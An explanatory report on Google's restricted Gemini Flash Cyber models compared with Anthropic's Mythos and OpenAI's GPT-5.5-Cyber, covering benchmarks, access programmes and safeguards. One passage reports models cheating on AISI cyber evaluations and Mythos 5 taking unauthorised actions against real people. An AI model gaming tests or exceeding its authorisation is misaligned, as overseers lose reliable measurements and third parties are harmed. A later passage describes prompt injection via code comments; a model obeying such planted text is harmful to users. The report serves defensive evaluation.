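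Google also did not describe the refusals or filters in the pilot version. Popa and Flynn report only that some tests ran "without safety guardrails", which shows that Google can remove them but not whether it did so for partners. In September, Google said that the successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, has "a more permissive set of mitigations" and is restricted for that reason. 3.5 Flash Cyber was probably similarly permissive, since a model that often refused to write exploits would have been of little use in CodeMender. In July, though, a government considering the pilot had no public information about which requests the model would refuse.

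## How it compares with Mythos, and what outside testers have shown

### Where the label came from

The description of Flash Cyber as a rival to Mythos came from journalists. On launch day, Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* that the model was "aimed straight at Anthropic". In Quartz's *Google is launching three new AI models*, Tolomia (2026) called it a tool "to rival Anthropic" and relayed CNBC's view that the release could help Google catch up. A day later, Humphrey (2026) made the same comparison in Chrome Unboxed's *Google is taking on Anthropic’s expensive Mythos model*. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models* (2026) refers to a bug-hunter that Google "keeps on a leash" but does not mention a rival.

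The label "Mythos rival" predates Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) used it for a version of GPT-5.5 on 7 May, and Field reported the same month that Google wanted to compete with Mythos through CodeMender.

Google presents Flash Cyber as a cheaper model that does one job about as well as larger ones, which is a narrower claim than matching Mythos's much broader abilities. Popa and Flynn call it a "cost-efficient and highly capable alternative to large, costly cybersecurity models" and do not name Mythos in their text. In the joint launch post, Google claims "competitive performance at the frontier" for Flash Cyber inside CodeMender, citing CyberGym.

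### What Anthropic claims for Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April as a general-purpose model that outperforms all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Google instead built Flash Cyber by adding security training to a lighter model.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system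 that runs most servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

The maintainers have fixed these flaws, so outsiders can examine them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that will let it prove later what it knew in April. Google has not identified the flaws that Flash Cyber found in its cloud services, but it could publish hashes for them too.

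Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners could use it on Google's cloud platform, among other platforms.

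Google therefore had access to Mythos Preview more than three months before it published results comparing Flash Cyber with the weaker Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave partners the model for defensive work, and its terms may not have allowed them to publish benchmark results. But lack of access does not explain why Google's private tests did not include Mythos.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. It also predicted that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities" would arrive soon, and Google announced Flash Cyber seven weeks later.

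A week after the expansion, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a public version of the same model. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has filters that pass security requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", but also that most users would find it comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

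The US government then ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the government approved. Google is also a US company, so a foreign government that depends on Flash Cyber could face a similar interruption.

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and lets security teams apply. As of November, Anthropic's newest restricted model was Mythos 5.2.

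### OpenAI's more graduated access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, which differ mainly in what the model will refuse. OpenAI illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, does both.

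OpenAI did not expect the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, though the full version in June scored higher. Axios reported that OpenAI still blocked users at the top level from stealing login details or writing malware.

In May, Axios reported that OpenAI let companies apply and gave them more freedom as it verified them, while Anthropic chose a small group of organisations. Google's July terms for Flash Cyber were closer to Anthropic's approach, because Google selected the users and published no way to apply. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach with its October programme.

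### The UK institute's simulated attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network named The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

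The Last Ones is a much broader task than any in Google's published tests of Flash Cyber. In the photo server described earlier, the 200-byte caption gives an attacker control of one machine. The Last Ones mostly tests whether the attacker can then move between machines and between parts of the network. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones: completed runs | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: completed runs |
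|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not stated | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports the first result for GPT-5.5 and concludes that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

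Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform similarly. The difference between three successes and two is meaningless, and even six against three is weak evidence, because two equally good models with success rates near 50% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, where every other model failed, adds some support for ranking it first. The average number of steps is also useful because it measures partial progress, which a count of completed runs does not.

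The simulations are easier than most real attacks on well-run companies. AISI starts the model inside the network, no defenders respond, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, but makes no claim about well-defended ones.

The results may also understate what the models can do, because AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. At list prices for input alone, before any discount for caching, 100 million tokens cost $2,500 with Mythos Preview and $150 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a Flash model could complete the attack at all, it could make many attempts for the price of one Mythos Preview run.

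AISI's shorter tests can no longer separate the strongest models. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes more serious misconduct during a test that month, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

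The simulations show what a restricted model could do for an attacker, which matters for deciding who should have it. They don't measure how well a model reads source code or writes patches, so a good result would not show that Mythos is better than Flash Cyber at CodeMender's job. Google has published no result of this kind for Flash Cyber.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more relevant to Flash Cyber's work because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them. The research group published it on 11 June, two days after Mythos 5 launched. Most of the evidence concerns Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI expects its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too.

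To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted the models' scores against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend is strong, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

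The review also explains why many people had thought the two models were equal. Some early comparisons, apparently including AISI's widely quoted result of three runs in ten, used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. Epoch AI puts CyberGym in this group, so Flash Cyber's near-tie with Mythos Preview there could hide a large difference in ability.

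Epoch AI collected these scores and did not run the models itself. Many came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own publications, and the companies sometimes used different test setups. The index is still harder to distort than a single benchmark, because a company would have to gain an unfair advantage on several at once.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a large increase in spending on searches, including Anthropic's $100 million in credits. A company that searches ten times as much code will probably find more flaws even with an older model.

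Reports from individual users conflict. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one genuine, low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. They had already checked the code with several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. The curl result is good evidence that the earlier tools were effective, but little evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on unscanned code.

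Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. This is partly because the model writes exploits well, so it can check its own findings.

This makes Google's case for a light model more plausible at the search stage. If older models could already find most flaws, a cheaper one that searches more code could keep up with Mythos. Flash Cyber is more likely to trail Mythos at the verification stage, where CodeMender needs a working exploit. Flash Cyber wrote one for a Google production service, but Google has not said how often it succeeds. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, would be a natural test of this, but Popa and Flynn report no result on it. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine Google chose for its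 private test, and scores how far each model gets toward running its own code.

Epoch AI's appendix also has a rare comparison of Google and its competitors on complete attacks. It identifies the harder set of challenges, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored zero in November 2025, as CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on it, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular told Epoch AI that the companies' scores were comparable. Gemini 3 Pro's zero is a poor guide to Flash Cyber, because Gemini 3 Pro was several months older than Mythos Preview and had no special security training. But Google has published nothing to show that Flash Cyber does better. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but warned that this time each company's tasks were different. It gave no figure for any Google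 model.

### No outside test of Flash Cyber

No government institute, academic group or customer appears to have published a test of Flash Cyber. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes cyber evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models, and of open-weight models such as Kimi K3, but none of Flash Cyber. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, so it may have tested the model privately.

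Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* comes closest to an independent comparison. It ranks combinations of models and harnesses on security tasks, but it includes the mainline 3.5 Flash rather than Flash Cyber, and it omits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It is also not fully independent, because Google owns Wiz. The table shows the share of 176 code vulnerability challenges that each of two models solved, counting the best of three attempts.

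| Model | In Claude Code (Anthropic's harness) | In Gemini CLI (Google's harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.4% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.1% | 29.8% |

Opus 4.6 leads by 11 percentage points in Anthropic's harness and trails by more than 17 in Google's. A swing this large adds to the doubt about Google's V8 test because the harness, which Google did not name, could alone explain Opus 4.6's last place.

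Google's access terms partly explain the lack of outside tests. Researchers can download an open-weight model, and AISI received early access to Mythos Preview. But Flash Cyber runs only inside CodeMender, so even an approved tester would be measuring the agent and the model together. An attack simulation would also need a different harness, because CodeMender scans source code and does not move through networks. Google would have to give testers more direct access than it offered its pilot users.

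### Where "rival" fits

The three companies' products overlap, but they serve different purposes.

| | Flash Cyber | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding, proving and patching flaws in source code | General-purpose model; its security uses range from scanning code to simulated attacks | Security research, including authorised attacks on live systems |
| Size (none published) | Google's light tier | Anthropic's top tier | Version of OpenAI's top model in May |
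| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Not published | $10 / $50 | Not given at launch |
| Access in summer 2026 | Governments and trusted partners, only through CodeMender | Mainly Project Glasswing partners | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Published outside evidence | None | AISI and Epoch AI, mainly on Mythos Preview | AISI, on GPT-5.5 |

Flash Cyber is a rival to Mythos Preview for organisations that want to secure their own code. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check software before release, two of the main uses Google proposes for Flash Cyber. A bank or telecommunications company with access to both might reasonably choose between them, and their CyberGym scores are no reason to rule out the cheaper one.

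The label is misleading for other security work. Anthropic expected its partners to use Mythos Preview for penetration testing, in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems, and for examining compiled programs without their source code. CodeMender did neither in July, so customers could not have used any skills Flash Cyber may have for these tasks.

Price was Google's main selling point, but Mythos has since become cheaper. A call of the size used earlier, with 100,000 tokens read and 10,000 written, cost $3.75 on Mythos Preview at its April price, $1.50 on Mythos 5 in June, and $1.20 on Mythos 5.2 in November. Five such calls to 3.5 Flash also cost $1.20. If Flash Cyber costs at least as much as its base model, a customer who needs all five calls no longer saves anything per search. Flash Cyber would still be cheaper for jobs that need only one or two calls, such as checking a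 small commit.

The evidence cannot show which model finds more flaws for the same money, raises fewer false alarms or writes better patches. It also cannot show how close Flash Cyber comes to Mythos at writing exploits or running a whole attack. An outside tester could compare them on code security by giving both the same budget, testing them on the same undisclosed flaws, and running each in its own company's harness and in a neutral one. Since April, Google has had the access to run much of this comparison itself, at least with Mythos Preview. If the partnership terms forbid publishing the results, it would need Anthropic's agreement to do so.

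## What changed with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a stronger security model, on 2 September 2026, 43 days after it announced 3.5 Flash Cyber. It came out alongside the mainline 3.8 Flash, Google's third Flash release in six weeks. Google built both 3.8 models on the same core model and says cybersecurity training accounts for part of that model's improvement in coding and reasoning. For the July release, Google had instead further trained an existing general-purpose model for security work.

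The new approach makes it harder to tell what the security version adds. Google had compared 3.5 Flash Cyber with its base model in several tests. In September, it compared 3.8 Flash Cyber with earlier Gemini models and other companies' models, but gave no figures for mainline 3.8 Flash on the same security tests. The two 3.8 models may have been trained quite differently, or they may differ mainly in what they refuse to do.

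### Not only for governments

Two articles wrongly presented Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a model only for governments. The Next Web titled its article on the September launch *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*. *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish column in iMagazine, also argued that states are handing Big Tech the keys to their infrastructure because they have no alternative. Its concern about dependence on one supplier is reasonable.

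Flynn says the Fairwind Program gives early access to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure (including healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance), and core technology platforms. Google's launch post for the model adds software maintainers. Other press coverage described the access more accurately. Markovic (2026), in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*, wrote that Google had reserved the model for vetted security teams, and SiliconANGLE mentioned technology firms and infrastructure operators as well as government agencies.

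Flynn counts more than 650 partners worldwide. Fewer may have the model, because Google DeepMind gives "a set of" Fairwind partners access to its cyber models. Google had that many partners on the day it launched the programme, so it must have recruited them beforehand, perhaps partly through the July pilot. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) still gave the figure as over 650 on 29 October.

Google shows some partners' logos but has published no full list. ThreatCluster, an automated news summary, names the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

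### The Fairwind rules

The July terms did not make clear to partners or the public who qualified and what they could do. Google has since published rules that clarify much of this.

| Question left open in July | Fairwind rule | Not in Google's summary of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Organisations in the listed groups that pass a background check on their security history and ethical record | Which countries are eligible, and what fails the check |
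| How do they apply? | By form or through their Google Cloud account team | How long a decision takes |
| What may they do? | Defensive work and academic research, including authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis | Whether they must own the code they examine |
| Which employees may use it? | Internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams | Whether Google inspects the partner's records of use |
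| May they pass it on? | No sharing, redistribution or sale | The penalty for doing so |

Partners must also use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which makes it harder to get around the access restrictions by stealing an approved user's login. An ordinary login code offers limited protection because an attacker can build a fake login page, persuade an employee to type the code into it, and use the code on the real site seconds later. A physical security key prevents this by checking the site's address before it responds.

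The rules also bar a government from giving the model to its own hackers, because they limit what the model can be used for and which teams have access. Google could withdraw access if it discovered misuse. But partners track their own employees' use, so Google would have difficulty detecting misuse by an intelligence service that controlled its own records. The background check is therefore especially important for governments, and Google has not said how it judges a state's "record of ethical operations".

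Some of the same rules keep the model away from organisations that need help. A regional hospital with no security team cannot qualify for access itself, and the contractor it would normally hire cannot share theirs. Volunteer software projects have a similar problem. Google promises maintainers priority access, but applying through a Google Cloud account team and meeting a rule about internal security departments is much easier for companies than for a few volunteers.

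Google Cloud customers without access to 3.8 Flash Cyber can use CodeMender with public models. Flynn also reports $36 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for 35 cyber clinics, which have given free support to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. He does not say that the clinics can use 3.8 Flash Cyber, although they would be an obvious way to extend its benefits to organisations without security staff.

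The permitted tasks also suggest that partners can use the model outside CodeMender. CodeMender works on source code, but the tasks include reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions, often without its source code. Google DeepMind says that partners "can use this model in CodeMender", whereas in the July pilot CodeMender was the only way to use Flash Cyber. Direct access would make the model more useful to penetration testers. It would also remove some of the protection that came from Google's control over each step, so Google would have to rely more on vetting.

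### Looser safeguards and a model card that omits the model

Google gives 3.8 Flash safeguards against cyber misuse, but 3.8 Flash Cyber has "a more permissive set of mitigations for cybersecurity". Mitigations are measures such as trained refusals and filters. If a security engineer asked for an exploit to prove that the photo server's caption flaw was real, 3.8 Flash might refuse, but 3.8 Flash Cyber presumably would not.

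The wording means fewer restrictions, not necessarily none. It also applies only to cybersecurity, so the Cyber version probably keeps the usual safeguards against helping with biological or chemical weapons. Google gives no examples of requests that 3.8 Flash Cyber accepts or refuses. OpenAI gave such examples for its own access levels in May, showing how each handled the same published flaw.

Google DeepMind's model card for 3.8 Flash does not mention the Cyber version. It lists six ways to reach the model, including the Gemini app and the public API, but not the Fairwind Program. The card's assessment of dangerous capabilities relies on tests of the previous model, 3.7 Flash, which reached none of the critical levels in Google's safety framework. Google DeepMind found no meaningful new capabilities in 3.8 Flash in the areas the framework covers, which include cyberattacks, and concluded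 that it was unlikely to reach those levels either.

This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that rigorous cybersecurity training helped produce "significant" gains in the shared core. Both could be true, since practice at finding security flaws might make a model a better programmer without making it much more useful to an attacker. Google DeepMind published no scores that would let outsiders check this.

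Looser safeguards alone do not stop the verdict from applying to 3.8 Flash Cyber, because the framework's critical levels concern what a model could do without safeguards. If the two versions differ mainly in what they refuse, the verdict on 3.8 Flash covers most of what matters. It would cover less if the Cyber version had extra security training, and Google says that it "focused specifically" on giving that version expert capabilities. The model card does not specify which case applies.

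### A higher CyberGym score and a broader private test

SiliconANGLE reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Google used all 1,507 tasks, its model solved about 1,299, or 45 more than 3.5 Flash Cyber. That gain is just large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. The 36-task lead over Mythos 5 is less certain.

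SiliconANGLE's comparison leaves out GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% in June. 3.8 Flash Cyber leads that model by only about nine tasks. Agents from security companies had also scored much higher by early September, with TrendAI's reaching 97%. Google nevertheless calls the result "frontier-level performance in autonomous vulnerability discovery". That wording is generous if Google again used the main version of CyberGym, which gives the agent a description of the flaw.

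Contamination is also harder to rule out for this model. Google DeepMind gives 3.8 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, though it warns that the model's knowledge in some areas is limited after January 2025. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025. If the Cyber version has the same cutoff, all the benchmark's flaws and fixes could have been in its training data.

Google acknowledges that CyberGym covers only C and C++, and it built a private benchmark to address this. The new benchmark tests whether a model can find many kinds of vulnerability in complex codebases written in 20 programming languages, and 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded more than 70% of the time. This is closer to the work that most companies need. A bank's payment system is more likely to use Java than C, and a typical flaw might let one customer see another's account without causing a crash.

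The model could perform much better in some languages than in others and still get the same average. If each language had the same number of tasks, a model that solved 90% of them in ten languages and 50% in the other ten would also score 70%. Google gives no breakdown by language and compares the result only with its own earlier models. By November, CodeMender supported 12 languages by default. Customers who use it for the others have to set them up themselves and cannot tell from the overall score how well the model will do in those languages.

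### Evidence that it can write patches

In July, none of Google's published tests measured patching, even though fixing flaws was the model's main selling point. In September, Google reported a result on CWE-Bench, a patching benchmark run by the AI company Collinear. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the types of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2% when only one answer per task counted, and a leading model that Google does not name scored 47.8%. Distinguishing a difference this small from chance would take tens of thousands of tasks, so the two are effectively tied. Google says its model cost significantly less to run. That puts it on what Google calls the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model in the comparison was both cheaper and better.

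Both models failed on more than half of the tasks. Flynn promises "verified, deployment-ready patches in minutes" instead of weeks of manual work, but the CWE-Bench score suggests that many difficult flaws will still need a person. CodeMender's checks should catch many bad patches, so failures should often waste computing time rather than break the customer's software. The weeks of manual work also include steps the model does not do, such as the customer's own review.

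Google's Chrome Security team reported a much larger advantage, with 3.8 Flash Cyber producing 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models. If all the models tried to fix the same flaws, the best competitor fixed at most 38% of them, even if Google's model fixed them all.

The model tied on CWE-Bench, an outside benchmark, but led by a factor of 2.6 on Google's own code. As with the July tests, the difference could come from Google's training on Chromium, refusals by the competing models or the harness, and Google names neither the harness nor the competitors. The Chrome result is good evidence that the model helps Google's engineers, but the CWE-Bench tie is a better guide to how much it would help everyone else.

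### What the lower cost means

Google also gave its first cost figures. Wiz ran 3.8 Flash Cyber and other leading models on an internal penetration testing benchmark. Google's model had 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall (the share of real flaws found) and cost 2.3 to 5.2 times less.

Google does not say whether the recall figures are percentages or percentage points. Either way, the model's cost per flaw found was at least 60% lower than its competitors'. This is the strongest published support for Google's argument that a light model can do the work of a large one for less money. But it comes from a company Google owns and leaves out the cost of checking false alarms.

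Google published no price for 3.8 Flash Cyber. Mainline 3.8 Flash had an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, less than half the price of 3.5 Flash. At those rates, a call with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost about $0.11, and five would cost $0.56, compared with $1.20 for one call of that size to Mythos 5.2.

If the Cyber version costs the same as the mainline one, five calls are again much cheaper than one call to Mythos. Google warns that 3.8 Flash may use more tokens on complex tasks because it "works harder", reasoning for longer and using tools more often. Even if each call used twice as many tokens, five would be slightly cheaper than one call to Mythos.

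### Did Google put patching before exploitation?

Google says it invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and "prioritized it over offensive capabilities like exploitation". This claim has some support, since Google built the model for an agent that writes patches, reported two results on patching and advertised no score for writing exploits.

The missing exploit score is weak evidence, though, because a developer might also withhold a score that was alarmingly high. 3.5 Flash Cyber had already written a reliable exploit for one of Google's production services in July. CodeMender still needs exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, so Google has a reason to keep improving the model's ability to write them. A model that is better at finding flaws is also more useful to attackers, regardless of how well it patches them.

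Google could support the claim by publishing patching and exploitation scores for both Cyber models. A much larger improvement in patching than in exploitation would suggest a real difference in priorities. Google DeepMind already lists scores that allow this kind of comparison for two later general-purpose models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, using CWE-bench for patching and ExploitGym for writing exploits.

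| Model | Patching (CWE-bench) | Exploitation (ExploitGym) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% |

Carbon failed 9% fewer patching tasks than Argon and 22% fewer exploitation tasks. Neither model is a version of 3.8 Flash Cyber, but the results show that Google's best models were soon improving at least as quickly at exploitation as at patching. By then, Google was also advertising the exploitation score. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the results do not show where Google spent its effort.

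These CWE-bench scores are probably not comparable with the 47.2% from September. Google DeepMind later switched to CWE-Bench v2, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1%. Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% in the table with Argon and Carbon, so that table may already have used v2. If so, part of the apparent rise from 47% to 71% in two months would come from the change of test.

### Gemini 4 goes to defenders first

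In the autumn, Google extended the Fairwind Program from a specialised light model to its most capable general-purpose ones. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first of these on 30 September. Trusted defenders received it without cyber guardrails, and everyone else had to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, as reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

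Google repeated the procedure in October with Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders would again get it first through Fairwind.

| Model | First offered to selected defenders | General release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
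| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |

Thirteen days is too short for most organisations to benefit much. Viernickel estimates that a patch alone takes 20 to 70 days. A defender who found a flaw with Carbon on the first day would probably still have been working on the patch when Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

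The vetted users may keep a more lasting advantage if they can still use a version with fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind says it designed Argon to refuse harmful requests, so the public version should be less useful to an attacker. Google's protection then depends less on who has the model and more on how well it refuses those requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted similar arrangements.

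*Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google tested Carbon without guardrails on three outside security benchmarks and ranked it first on all of them. On ExploitGym, Carbon scored 54.8%, against 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model launched in November.

Constantin also relays a new claim from Google's Chrome team that Carbon was more than ten times better at writing high-quality patches than another lab's large frontier model. Google did not name the lab. If this means that Carbon wrote more than ten times as many good patches for the same set of flaws, the other model fixed fewer than 10% of them. Yet every competitor in Google's table scored at least 58% on CWE-bench. Such a wide gap on Chrome alone suggests that the other model refused many of the tasks, or that Google's test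 favoured its own model in some other way.

Google also improved the models' resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Code scanners are exposed to this because someone contributing to an open-source project could add a comment telling the model to ignore a nearby flaw or to run a harmful command while building the program. Google reported a "significant leap" in resistance for the 3.8 models on tests by the security company Gray Swan. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon and none against Carbon. An attacker who keeps adapting might still succeed, so CodeMender's sandbox and human review remain necessary.

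### What became of the Flash Cyber models

Google does not appear to have announced the retirement of 3.5 Flash Cyber, but the model has little role left. The September launch post mentions it only as an older model that 3.8 Flash Cyber beat on CyberGym. Flynn called 3.8 Flash Cyber Google's most advanced cyber model and made it the one that Fairwind partners would use.

3.8 Flash Cyber may also have been short-lived. By late November, Google DeepMind was calling the programme's model "Gemini for cyber", without a version number. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators will get "Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber" and CodeMender. Japan's government is one of the few publicly named as due to receive one of Google's restricted security models.

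The change makes outside testing somewhat easier, because researchers can at least examine the public versions of Gemini 4. In November, for example, Vals AI ran Argon on its CyberBench. The nearest equivalent for 3.8 Flash Cyber is the CWE-Bench result, which Google itself released. Neither 3.8 Flash Cyber nor its predecessor appears to have a published evaluation by a government institute or named customer.
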